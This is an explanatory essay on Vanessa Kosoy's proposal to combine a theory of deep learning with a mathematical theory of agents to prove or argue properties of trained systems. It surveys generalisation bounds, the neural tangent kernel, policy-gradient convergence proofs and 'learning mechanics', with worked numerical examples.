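# Combining a theory of deep learning with a theory of agents to prove properties of trained systems

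## The proposal and the concepts it rests on

Most current artificial intelligence uses deep learning. Engineers choose the general shape of a program that contains a very large number of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure changes those numbers until the program does well on examples or in practice runs. Nobody can yet derive from this procedure, in general, what the finished program will do in a situation its makers never tried. The theory of agents is a separate body of mathematics about systems that pursue goals. It has theorems about which decisions are best given what a system knows, how fast it can learn, and what must be true of anything that performs well. But these theorems apply to agents that mathematicians define on paper, and a trained program does not come with a proof that it is one of them.

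In an interview with Will Petillo, Vanessa Kosoy, who leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), proposed combining a theory of deep learning, or at least some strong conjectures about it, with the theory of agents she is building. Researchers could use this "composite theory" to prove properties of systems built with deep learning, or to give strong arguments that the systems have those properties. The question is whether such a combination can establish how a trained system will behave, and under what conditions.

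Kosoy offered the composite theory as one of three routes from a theory of agents to safer AI. A second is to use the theory to design new learning algorithms, different from deep learning, that researchers understand from the start. The third is to reason by analogy, and her example is Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table with an entry for each action in each situation. It uses experience to correct each entry towards the total reward that follows from the action. For a finite table, mathematicians have proved that the entries converge to the right values if the learner keeps trying every action in every situation and shrinks its corrections at a suitable rate. Deep Q-learning replaces the table, which would be impossibly large for a video game, with a neural network. The proof does not apply to the network, but the design of deep Q-learning is based on the provable algorithm.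 Kosoy can imagine similar arguments for safety, in which there is a rigorous argument that a toy algorithm is aligned (that it pursues what its users want) and a practical algorithm resembles it.

An analogy needs the least new mathematics, but the resemblance may fail at the point that matters. New algorithms would allow the cleanest proofs, but nobody would use them unless they could compete with deep learning. Only the composite theory would yield theorems about the kind of system companies already build. Some research serves more than one route. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for CORAL, Kosoy expects that a theory of how learners exploit the world's division into parts may either explain why deep learning generalises as it does or lead to competitive alternatives with strong guarantees.

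### Networks, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function made of many simple steps. Each step multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds the results and applies a fixed operation such as replacing every negative value with zero. The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, written together as θ. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, characterise a deep learning system by its architecture (the arrangement of the steps), its data, its task and its learning rule. The task takes the form of a loss L(θ), a number that measures how badly the network does on the data. The usual learning rule is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

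θ_new = θ − s·∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss and s is the step size. For example, a single parameter θ might start at 0, with loss (θ − 3)² and s = 0.1. The slope at 0 is −6, so the first step moves θ to 0.6 and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. The next step moves θ to 1.08, and later steps bring it closer to 3.

This loss has one valley, and gradient descent has been proved to reach the bottom of such bowl-shaped (convex) functions. The loss of a real network has a more complicated shape. As Kosoy explained to Petillo, it has even been proved that on some problems no algorithm can find the right answer in feasible time, although a network could represent it exactly. Networks nonetheless succeed on text, sound and images. Kosoy infers that the world has some general property that makes it learnable, perhaps that it consists of parts that separate by scale in space and time, but she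 knew of no theory that explains it. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the complexity of the interactions rather than to a lack of access, since researchers can record every parameter and gradient during training.

Training data alone do not determine what a network learns. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that infinitely many functions match the same training examples and differ everywhere else. The function that training produces depends on the training procedure's inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data about equally well. A composite theory would need to describe this bias because the network's behaviour in new situations depends on it.

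### Policies, regret and belief

In reinforcement learning, a system acts in an environment and learns from a number, called the reward, that scores the result, rather than from correct answers supplied to it. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to its actions, or to probabilities over them. Kosoy uses "agent" to mean a system with goals that learns sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make long-term plans. Every such agent has a policy, but so do systems that are not agents in this sense, such as thermostats.

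To judge a policy, learning theorists compare it with the best one available. The shortfall is the regret. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a learner that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, and they define its regret over T rounds as

R_T = T·V* − (expected total reward)

where V* is the best value per round open to someone who knows the true hypothesis about the environment. In their setting a hypothesis describes the environment only in part, so they compute V* for the worst case that the true hypothesis allows. In the simpler case where the best option pays 0.7 per round on average, a learner that expects to collect 660 over 1,000 rounds has a regret of 700 − 660 = 40, or 0.04 per round.

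The key question for learning is how fast regret grows. Kosoy and Pathak prove that, for one class of problems, a fast algorithm keeps regret after T rounds to about the square root of T. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this limits regret to 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the limit on average regret per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Because the bound applies to total regret, an occasional round can still go badly, even late in learning.

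Many theories of agents also describe what the agent believes. The prior is the probability the agent gives each hypothesis before seeing any data, and the posterior is the probability it gives each one after taking the data into account. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that a certain door is open 90% of the time or 20% of the time, and then finds the door open. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, which gives 0.45 and 0.10, and rescales the results to sum to one. The posterior for the first hypothesis is 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. A Bayes-optimal policy chooses actions to maximise expected reward under such beliefs. Some theories of deep learning apply the same calculation to the possible settings of a network's parameters.

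Regret and loss both depend on which situations they are averaged over. The training distribution is the set of situations used in training, together with how often each occurs. Distribution shift is any difference between those situations and the ones the system encounters in use. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a detector that learns from pictures of cows on grass, comes to rely on the background, and fails to recognise a cow on sand.

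The second example, a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers, does not depend on a distribution shift. Suppose, using invented figures, that model A's loss is 0.01 lower than model B's on ordinary roads, which make up 99.9% of the data, and 5 higher on rare hazards, which make up the other 0.1%. Averaged over all the data, A's advantage on ordinary roads is 0.00999 and its disadvantage on hazards is 0.005, so A has the lower loss even though it is far more likely to hit something. Low average loss is therefore evidence of safety only to the extent that the loss and the distribution give dangerous situations their proper weight.

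### An argument in four lines

With these terms the general form of a composite argument fits into four lines:

1. With probability at least 1 − η, training yields a policy with regret at most ε on distribution D.
2. The deployed system and its environment meet conditions E.
3. Under conditions E, every policy with that regret has property P.
4. So the deployed system has property P with probability at least 1 − η.

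Line 1 is a learning claim, a statement about what a given training procedure produces. The conditions E are the linking assumptions, the premises needed to apply a theorem about agents to this particular network. Line 3 is the agent theorem, and line 4 follows logically from the rest. ε is the size of the shortfall the argument allows, and η is the probability that the learning claim fails altogether.

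Suppose a robot carries parcels across a warehouse. Each task is a floor layout with a start and a destination, drawn from a distribution D. The reward is 1 if the parcel arrives without a collision and 0 otherwise, and regret is the average shortfall per task. Let ε be 0.02 and η be 0.05. The conditions E are that the tasks in use come from D, that some policy could complete every task without a collision, and that the reward really is 0 whenever the robot hits something. The agent theorem then follows in two steps. The best policy earns 1 per task, so a policy with regret of at most 0.02 earns at least 0.98 on average. Since rewards are either 0 or 1, the robot fails on at most 2% of tasks, and every collision is a failure. Property P is a collision rate of at most 2%, or at most 20 expected collisions in 1,000 deliveries.

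Line 2 is the empirical one. No derivation can show that a real warehouse matches the description in E, so someone has to inspect it. If the collision sensor misses glass partitions, or the night shift stacks pallets in layouts that never occurred in training, the theorem is still true but the robot can still hit things. Uncertainty about E also lowers the probability that engineers can claim for property P. If they put the chance that E fails at 10%, they can claim P with a probability of only 85%, because that 10% may add to the theorem's own 5% chance of failure. The 5% is calculated but the 10% is a judgement, so the total is no more reliable than that judgement.

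Line 1 can rest on theory or measurement, and today it would rest on measurement. The engineers freeze the policy, run it on 10,000 fresh tasks from D and count, say, 70 failures, a rate of 0.007. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, adds a margin of √(ln(1/η)/2n), which is about 0.012 for n = 10,000 tasks and η = 0.05. The sum is just under 0.02, as the argument requires. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also fix the learned system before evaluating it, so their bounds hold however complex the system is.

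A test can supply the learning claim, but only after training, only for the distribution that the engineers can sample, and only for failures that somebody can recognise. A theory of deep learning could supply the claim before anyone runs the system. It could also support claims richer than a failure rate, such as which of many equally successful policies the training will favour. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua address the limits of a single test differently, by replacing the one loss and distribution with a large family of requirements, each with its own loss, distribution and acceptable threshold. Success on requirements that the system did not encounter in training is then evidence about the rest of the family. They acknowledge that choosing requirements that faithfully capture what people want remains an open problem, which is line 2 in a different form.

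### Proofs, conjectures and measurements

Composite arguments can differ a good deal in strength. At one end is a complete proof about a mathematical model, in which the environment, the learner and the reward are all defined on paper. Kosoy and Pathak's theorem is such a proof, and it holds for every hypothesis in their class, but the class requires linear rewards and linear constraints on the outcomes. They also show that several slight generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, which means that computer scientists expect no fast algorithm for them. The guarantee may therefore not hold when reality differs slightly from the model. They call the work a small step towards solving alignment.

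A weaker kind of argument is a proof that rests on a conjecture, which Kosoy compares to proofs in cryptography. The designers of some encryption schemes have proved that anyone who breaks the scheme could also factor very large numbers quickly. Nobody has proved that fast factoring is impossible, but a great many people have tried and failed to do it, which is strong evidence for the conjecture. A composite theory might rest in the same way on a conjecture about deep learning. Kosoy offers a candidate in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), where she finds it plausible that existing networks already learn according to what she calls a frugal universal prior, one that favours simple hypotheses, is rich enough to describe the real world and still permits efficient learning. This conjecture is much less developed than those in cryptography. Factoring is a precise problem that anyone can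 work on, but defining the frugal universal prior is still a goal of her research.

Other arguments rest partly on measurements, such as the robot's 10,000 test runs. The theory of deep learning may well be partly empirical too. Simon and colleagues, who argue that such a theory is emerging, expect it to resemble physics and to favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds. Such a law could support line 1 very strongly within the range where experimenters have checked it. It would not be a theorem, and outside that range its support would depend on how well anyone understood why it holds.

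All of these depend on assumptions about the real system. Kosoy makes this point about the strongest kind by comparing it to a provably secure protocol, which does not protect a user who chooses a birthday as the password. Someone must likewise verify that the assumptions of an alignment proof hold in the actual implementation, and that may take knowledge of physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology. She argues that the proof still makes the problem smaller, because people need only become confident in a stated list of premises instead of trusting a chain of heuristic steps, any of which may be wrong or may hide an assumption. Engineers have the same aim when they write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe.

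### The case for wanting a theory

Kosoy told Petillo that the main reason to develop a theory, rather than rely on companies to observe their systems and correct what goes wrong, is that researchers cannot reliably extrapolate from experiments without one. They may measure a trend and miss a later phase transition, after which behaviour follows a different pattern, or developers may switch to algorithms that behave in entirely different ways. In most engineering this is tolerable, since people can learn from the failures. Kosoy is concerned with failures on the scale of a global catastrophe, after which there would be no further trials.

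Her other reason is that she thinks disputes over whether a design is safe rest on informal philosophical reasoning with no solid ground. Whenever one side offers an example, the other replies that the case is not really similar. She compares this with climate change, where forecasts have wide margins of error but physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet. If there were only a correlation between carbon dioxide and warming, people could argue about the cause forever. She allows that a theory of AI might turn out to be reassuring.

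These are good reasons to want a theory, but they do not show that a theory of agents should come first. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* argues that empirical study of neural networks is a more tractable way to find principles that last. It shares the worry that methods found by trial and error will fail on future systems, but holds that researchers on the foundations of agency have made little progress because they assume so little about how those systems work. Kosoy keeps her theory general because she does not know whether today's algorithms will be the ones that matter, and because she wants it to cover humans too, so that it can describe how an AI might learn human values. The two programmes need not compete in a composite argument, which can use facts about particular networks in the learning claim and general facts about agents in the theorem.

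This division leaves Kosoy's proposal dependent on work that she has chosen not to lead. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists deep learning theory among its research directions but gives it low priority, partly because it already gets much attention from academic researchers and partly because a breakthrough could make AI systems more capable as well as better understood. She works instead on the theory of agents, where she still faces hard technical problems such as irreversible mistakes and environments too complex for the learner to describe exactly. Confidence that others will develop the deep learning theory she needs is limited. According to *Quick Paper Review*, a commentary on the paper by Simon and colleagues, pessimism about deep learning theory is the prevailing view among people who build AI systems, among academics, including some who used to work on it, and in all but three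 or four independent safety groups.

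## What theories of deep learning can state about a trained network

Deep learning theory already contains many theorems, whether or not it ever becomes a complete account. How useful each theorem is in a composite argument depends on the learning claim it could supply for line 1, including what it implies about the trained network, for which inputs, and under which assumptions. The most familiar claim is that a network that did well on its training examples will do about as well on new examples from the same source.

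### Generalisation bounds

The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's average loss on new data and its average loss on its training data. Hoeffding's inequality covered the robot's test runs, but it would not have covered its training tasks. Training selects a network because it does well on the training tasks, and among a great many candidates some will do well by luck. A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") adds a charge for this selection. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, use it in this form:

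R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ·√[(L(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here h is the trained network, R(h) is its expected loss on new data, and R̂(h) is its average loss on n training examples. The examples must be independent draws from the same distribution as the new data. The loss lies between 0 and Δ, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. L(h) is the length in bits of a description of the network, written in a code fixed before anyone sees the data. No complete description in this code is the beginning of another.

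The L·ln 2 term in the bound above comes from dividing the permitted probability of failure among the candidate networks. For a single fixed network, Hoeffding's margin is Δ·√(ln(1/η)/2n). The bound must cover every network that training might have selected, so each candidate gets its own failure probability, η = δ·2^(−L). In a code of this kind, the values 2^(−L) sum to at most 1 over all candidates, so the chance that the margin fails for any of them is at most δ. Putting this η into Hoeffding's margin turns ln(1/η) into L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ), which gives the bound. The values 2^(−L) act as a prior over networks, but the bound holds even if that prior is a poor one, which only makes the L·ln 2 term larger.

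Suppose an image classifier, with a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, gets 5% of a million training images wrong. If the network compresses to 10 kilobytes, L is 80,000 bits. With δ = 0.01, the numerator is about 55,456, division by two million gives 0.0277, and the square root is 0.167. With 99% confidence, the error rate on new images is at most 21.7%. Now suppose the network has 10 million parameters and the shortest description anyone can find uses 4 bits for each. The square root rises to 3.72, and the bound on the error rate becomes 377%. Such a bound is called vacuous because it is true but uninformative. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the vacuous bounds that classical methods give for language models largely to their very large number of parameters. In this example, the square root falls below 1 only if the description is shorter than about 2.9 million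 bits, or 0.29 bits per parameter.

Progress has therefore depended on compression. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces this progress from a 2017 bound by Dziugaite and Roy, for networks whose parameters are drawn at random from a distribution, to a 2022 bound of 40.9% on the error of the image classifier MobileViT. For language models, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) treated whole documents as independent examples. There are few documents compared with parameters, so this required extreme compression, and *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) argues that the compressed models write poor text. It instead counts tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and predicts) and obtains non-vacuous bounds for models with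 up to 70 billion parameters.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, then tightened the token-level bound. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, in units called nats. The gap is at most

C·ln V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + q

C is essentially the length of the model's description, in nats, divided by the number of training tokens. V is the number of different tokens, so ln V is the loss from random guessing. Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token. The third term is the loss added by mixing a little random guessing into the predictions, which prevents one confident mistake from having an unlimited loss. The last term, q, is the loss added by rounding the parameters to fit them into fewer bits.

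Their example uses a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so ln V is about 11. For each parameter there are 20 training tokens and 3 bits, which makes C about 1/9. With Σ and q each around 1/10, the four terms are 1.22, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.10, which add up to about 1.8 nats. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound guarantees an average loss of at most 3.8 nats on new tokens. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats to about 45, so the guarantee is loose but still far better than guessing at random among all 50,000.

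The largest term depends on how short a description of the network exists. The length of a list of rounded parameters grows with their number, however little the network has learned. Qiu and colleagues made a substantial advance by describing the training instead. A student network generates candidate batches of text from its own predictions, using a random number generator with a known seed. A teacher network, which learns from real data, accepts one candidate by a rule that makes the accepted batches follow the teacher's distribution, and the student trains on that batch. Anyone who has the starting network, the seed and the list of accepted candidates can rebuild the student exactly. Each entry in the list takes few bits when the student and teacher nearly agree, so the description's total length is roughly their accumulated disagreement.

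For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the description takes about one bit per parameter. If the other numbers in the illustration stay the same and q drops out, C falls to 0.035 and the guaranteed gap to about 0.7 nats. Qiu and colleagues report that their bound is tighter than an idealised one that assumes 4-bit rounding with no loss of accuracy, and they claim the best guarantees so far for models with billions of parameters. The bound tightens as models grow. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose, because the description grew faster than the training loss fell. The guarantee covers only the student, and they have no comparable description of the teacher that learned directly from the data.

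These bounds concern the average loss in predicting the next token of real text. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the model's own writing may matter more. When the model writes, each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* adds that the bounds may miss other features, such as biases. The bounds also can't supply line 1 before training, since they require the training loss and a description of the finished network. An ordinary test on fresh data, like the robot's, gives a tighter figure with less work. The bounds are mainly useful as explanations, because they connect success on new data with a measurable property of the trained network.

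### Why a theory must assume something about the data

A generalisation bound is useful only for a network that already fits its training data reasonably well, and no theory can guarantee that training will find such a network for all data. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo et al., 2025) restates a 1986 theorem of Goldreich and others that makes this limit precise. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and much of cryptography depends on them. Under that assumption, there are families of fairly small logical circuits that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples of their inputs and outputs, whatever form its hypotheses take.

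Gradient descent cannot learn every function that a network can compute, and encryption provides an example. Suppose a small circuit uses a secret 128-bit key to turn each input into a single bit, and its outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. A network of moderate size could compute the circuit exactly, but a learner that could predict its output for new inputs would have broken the encryption. The examples do contain enough information to make good predictions. Once the design is public, describing the circuit takes only the 128 bits of the key, so by the PAC-Bayes bound any key that fits 10,000 examples perfectly has an error rate of at most 7% on new ones, with 99% confidence. The difficulty is finding that key among 2^128 possibilities. A claim that gradient descent will learn must therefore assume that the data are not like this.

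Danhofer and colleagues propose that theories should start from compositional sparsity. A function of d variables is compositionally sparse if it can be built from simpler functions that each depend on a small, fixed number of variables, and the number of these simpler functions grows no faster than a polynomial in d. An example is g(h(x₁, x₂), k(x₃, x₄)), where g, h and k each take two inputs. A network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε^(−d) parameters to approximate such a function to accuracy ε, while a deep network whose connections mirror the composition needs on the order of d·ε^(−2). With 10 variables and an accuracy of 0.1, the first network may need 10 billion parameters and the second 1,000, ignoring constants.

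Danhofer and colleagues also prove that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse, because the calculation translates into a circuit of simple gates. The assumption of sparsity is therefore easy to accept, but it can explain less, since the encryption circuit is compositionally sparse too. They recognise this limit and say that sparsity explains how deep networks can represent the functions people care about, but that something more is needed to explain how networks learn them.

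More specific kinds of structure do make learning feasible. One example is a staircase function such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each variable is 1 or −1. On random inputs, the product x₁x₂x₃ alone is uncorrelated with any single variable or pair, so a learner that improves in small steps can't build up to it from a simpler part. In the sum, it can learn x₁ first, then x₁x₂, then the product of all three. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that gradient descent, applied layer by layer to a specialised deep network, learns such functions in polynomial time. Intermediate answers help in a similar way. A learner can learn any efficiently computable function if it has training examples for each simple part. This may partly explain why language models benefit from working through problems in steps.

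A composite argument would need separate evidence for an assumption of this kind, such as evidence that driving or conversation has the structure a particular theorem requires. Simon and colleagues list the structure of natural data among the field's open problems.

### The neural tangent kernel

Another way to make training tractable is to simplify the network instead of the data. Near its starting parameters θ₀, a network behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters:

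f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) lists the slope of the output with respect to each parameter at the start. The linearised network can still be a complicated function of the input x, but with squared error its loss has the bowl shape on which gradient descent provably succeeds. Its training depends on a quantity called the neural tangent kernel (NTK),

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

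which measures how much a training step on input x′ changes the output for input x.

For example, the network f(x) = a·w·x has two parameters, which start at a = 1 and w = 2. The slopes are 2x for a and x for w, so K(x, x′) = 5xx′. The only training example is x′ = 1, with the correct answer 3. The network outputs 2, so the error is 1. A gradient step of size 0.01 on half the squared error should raise the output for x = 2 by 0.01 × K(2, 1) × 1 = 0.1, from 4 to 4.1. The actual step moves a to 1.02 and w to 2.01, which raises the output to 4.1004. The approximation is good because the parameters have barely moved.

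Most networks have to move much further to fit their data. In a very wide network, however, each parameter needs to move only a tiny distance for the combined effect on the output to be large. If the starting weights shrink with width at the usual rate, the linear approximation becomes exact as the width goes to infinity. For squared error and small steps, training to a perfect fit then has an exact solution:

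f(x) = f(x; θ₀) + Σᵢ cᵢ·K(x, xᵢ)

The coefficients cᵢ take the values that make the formula give the correct answers for the training inputs xᵢ. In the linearised toy network, the single coefficient is 0.2, so the trained function is 2x + 0.2·5x = 3x.

This claim about learning is unusually strong because it gives the trained network's output for every input, including inputs far from the training data. In the example, the output at x = 100 is 300. The claim also makes the inductive bias explicit, because the architecture determines K, and K determines how the network generalizes between and beyond its training examples. Simon and colleagues report that the kernel can accurately predict the average error of such networks on new data.

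The linearised regime is limited because the network's internal features hardly change during training. Features are the intermediate quantities that the inner layers compute, such as the presence of an edge in an image. In this regime, training can only reweight the features that the random starting parameters happened to provide. Real networks learn features suited to the task, so according to Simon and colleagues, predictions from this regime often exaggerate how many examples a real network needs. If designers scale down the network's output more strongly as the width grows, the weights have to move further and the features do change, even at infinite width. That regime is more realistic, but it has no comparably general solution. The linearised regime may still be realistic for fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing language model further for a particular purpose. Simon and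 colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning takes place close to this regime.

### A convergence proof for reinforcement learning

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Policy Gradient Methods*, used this almost linear behaviour to connect a theory of deep learning with reinforcement learning. They studied policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a policy's parameters in a direction that raises its expected reward. They proved that, under certain assumptions, such a method finds a policy close to the best possible one, and they knew of no earlier guarantee of this kind for policy gradient methods that use neural networks.

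The environment in the proof is a Markov decision process, which means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. The score of a policy π is its expected discounted reward,

J(π) = (1 − γ)·E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Two networks take part in training. The actor gives each action a score in each state, and the policy chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their scores. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the current policy from then on. Each network has one hidden layer of m units. Both start from the same random weights, and neither can move further than a total distance R from them.

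Wang and colleagues assume that, for every policy, the true Q belongs to a class of functions that very wide networks of this kind can approximate while their weights stay close to their starting values. They also assume that the probabilities of states are not concentrated in thin slices of the input space and that the sampling noise is limited. The learner must be able to draw independent samples of the situations its current policy leads to. Drawing some of these samples requires restarting the environment with probability 1 − γ at every step. With γ = 0.99, that is once in 100 steps on average, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible in the real world. The policies that arise in training must also sufficiently cover the states and actions that the best policy would reach.

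The proof begins with the critic, which learns by comparing its estimate for one step with the reward it receives plus its own discounted estimate for the next step, then adjusting its estimate to reduce the difference. This procedure can fail to converge when the critic is a neural network. But while the weights stay close to their starting values, the critic is almost linear, and its error falls towards zero as the network gets wider, provided it takes enough correction steps.

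The next part uses the critic's estimates to update the actor. Because the two networks have the same shape and starting weights, their features are nearly the same, and an update can add the critic's estimates to the actor's scores with little error. The update multiplies the probability of each action by roughly exp(s·Q), where s is the step size and Q is the critic's estimate for that action, and then rescales the probabilities. If two actions are equally likely and have Q values of 0.7 and 0.2, a step of 0.1 raises the probability of the better one to about 51.2%.

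It remains to show that these small shifts add up to a good policy. Wang and colleagues measure the distance between the best policy and the current one by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Apart from error terms, each update reduces this divergence by an amount proportional to how far the current policy falls short of the best. The first policy chooses among all |A| actions with equal probability, so the divergence starts at no more than ln |A|, and it can never fall below zero. The policy therefore cannot keep falling far short for long, because every update with a large shortfall uses up a large part of a limited total. With a step size of 1/√T, at least one of the T policies produced in training has an expected shortfall J(π*) − J(π) of the order of

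ln |A| / ((1 − γ)·√T)

where π* is the best policy. To a hundredfold increase in the number of updates there corresponds a tenfold reduction in this limit.

This is close to an ideal line 1. It limits the regret of the policies that a specified training procedure produces, and it can be obtained without testing the finished system. But the conditions are severe. The width must be at least on the order of R¹⁰·T⁶, so halving the limit on regret requires four times as many updates and 4,096 times the width. With R = 10 and only 100 updates, the required width is on the order of 10²² units. Smaller networks may well succeed, but the proof does not cover them.

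Under the same condition, the network's features remain essentially random, and training only finds a good way of combining them. If the weights move a total distance of at most 10 across 10²² units, the typical movement per unit is at most 10^(−10), whereas each unit's weights start with a length of about 1. Kosoy is concerned with agents that learn sophisticated models of the world, and a proof that depends on almost fixed features does not describe how a network could learn such a model.

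The coverage requirement is also hard to meet. Wang and colleagues express it as a limit on coefficients that compare how often the best policy and the current one visit each state. Suppose the best policy for the parcel robot spends half its time in an aisle where the current policy spends 0.01% of its time. The ratio is 5,000, and the relevant coefficient is at least √(0.0001 × 5,000²) = 50. If the current policy never enters the aisle, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. The engineers would therefore need to know that training explores the places the best policy visits before they could rely on the theorem that training succeeds.

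Wang and colleagues obtained a weaker result for the plain version of the algorithm, which follows the slope of the expected reward without correcting for how the parameters affect the policy. This version reaches a point where no small permitted change would help, but that point is close to the best policy only if a further condition holds. They also note that Liu and others did similar work in the same year on proximal policy optimisation, another widely used method, and obtained the same 1/√T rate.

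### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues want a theory that gives up some of this rigour to describe realistic networks. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the mechanics of moving bodies, and they argue from five lines of evidence that it is beginning to emerge. The NTK has already illustrated two of them, which are simplified settings that theorists can solve exactly and limits, such as infinite width, that make large systems simpler. Another solvable setting is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several matrices and leaves out the non-linear steps. Under suitable starting conditions, it learns the strongest relationships between inputs and outputs first and weaker ones later. Ordinary networks often learn simple patterns first too.

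The third line of evidence is that simple laws describe some measurements of very complicated networks. The best known are scaling laws. In the form that Finzi and colleagues use, the loss of a language model with N parameters and D training tokens is approximately

E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss that no model could avoid and the other constants come from fitting the formula to experiments. With β = 0.37, ten times as much data divides the last term by about 2.3. A developer can fit such a law to small models and estimate the loss of a larger one before training it, which none of the generalisation bounds allow. However, Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents from the data and architecture.

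Another law concerns the curvature of the loss. In a valley with curvature λ, a gradient step of size s multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − sλ. The loss (θ − 3)² has a curvature of 2, so a step size of 0.1 multiplies the distance by 0.8, while a step size of 1.1 multiplies it by −1.2 and overshoots further each time. Steps are stable only if λ is below 2/s. When researchers train typical networks with gradient descent on the full dataset, the sharpest curvature rises to about 2/s and stays near there. Theorists can now explain that it stops rising because overshooting pushes the parameters towards flatter regions. For several algorithms, they can model the whole path of training as smooth descent on the loss plus a penalty for curvature. This is a partial account of inductive bias, since it identifies a kind of solution that training tends to reach. It is still unclear how this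 tendency affects the features a network learns or how well it performs on new data.

Theorists have worked out how the step size and starting weights should change with a network's width, so engineers can tune the step size on a small model and use it on a much larger one. Different architectures also often arrive at similar results. Image generators with quite different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and the internal representations of language and vision models become more alike as the models improve. If these similarities are real, a claim about learning established for one network is more likely to hold for others. Simon and colleagues caution that, according to recent work, the apparent convergence of representations depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

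Simon and colleagues make a modest case that learning mechanics is relevant to AI safety. They argue that a technology nobody can describe clearly is difficult to regulate, and they think learning mechanics could identify the variables that matter for reliability and control. They expect it to help safety mainly through mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Interpretability researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, and a theory of training could show when this is true and why such structures form. Simon and colleagues do not propose theorems about how a trained agent will behave.

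Their preference for average behaviour also makes the theory harder to use in a safety argument. They expect the theory to break down in small-scale, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and they accept this in return for a simple account of the cases they care about. That trade-off is reasonable in physics, but a safety argument may have to cover a situation that is special because an adversary constructed it or because it rarely occurs.

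Simon and colleagues reply to several reasons for doubting that the theory is possible or worthwhile. One is that decades of work have failed to produce it. They answer that successful deep learning is recent, that there are now many more systems to measure and people working on them, and that major sciences usually take decades to develop. They agree that current theory deals with objects far simpler than a large language model, but point out that theories of small parts of the system, such as the rules for choosing a step size, are already useful. Some doubters think the field needs a theory of data instead, while Simon and colleagues think it needs both. Others expect AI to solve the problem first. Simon and colleagues think breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI, and that human oversight will in any case require a theory people can understand.

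The objection that bears most directly on a composite theory is that microscopic accounts of training miss the model's high-level behaviour, which is what matters. Proponents of learning mechanics reply that three levels of study are all necessary: learning mechanics, which they compare to physics; interpretability, which they compare to biology; and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals, which they compare to psychology. But many theorems about agents start from a system's goals, which this scheme places at the level furthest from learning mechanics. Learning mechanics could supply a claim about what an agent pursues only if something connected the two levels.

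A harsher criticism is that mainstream theorists have worked on the wrong problems. Expected loss is a weak foundation for claims about behaviour away from the training data. Theorems about what networks can represent tend either to be too general to rule out much or to depend on functions contrived for the proof. Classical bounds cover every function that a network could compute, although the one that training selects may be far simpler. Theorists can also compete for years to tighten bounds without predicting anything that experimenters had not already observed.

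The evidence partly supports this criticism. The compression bounds measure the individual network and are no longer vacuous for large language models. Experiments have confirmed predictions from scaling laws and from the rules for transferring step sizes. But compositional sparsity is too general to explain learning by itself, and Simon and colleagues themselves regard linearised networks as unrealistic in critical ways. They see singular learning theory, an alternative that studies the geometry of the loss around particular solutions, as a way to pursue the same goal with different tools. The complaint about expected loss is the hardest to answer because few results extend to unfamiliar inputs.

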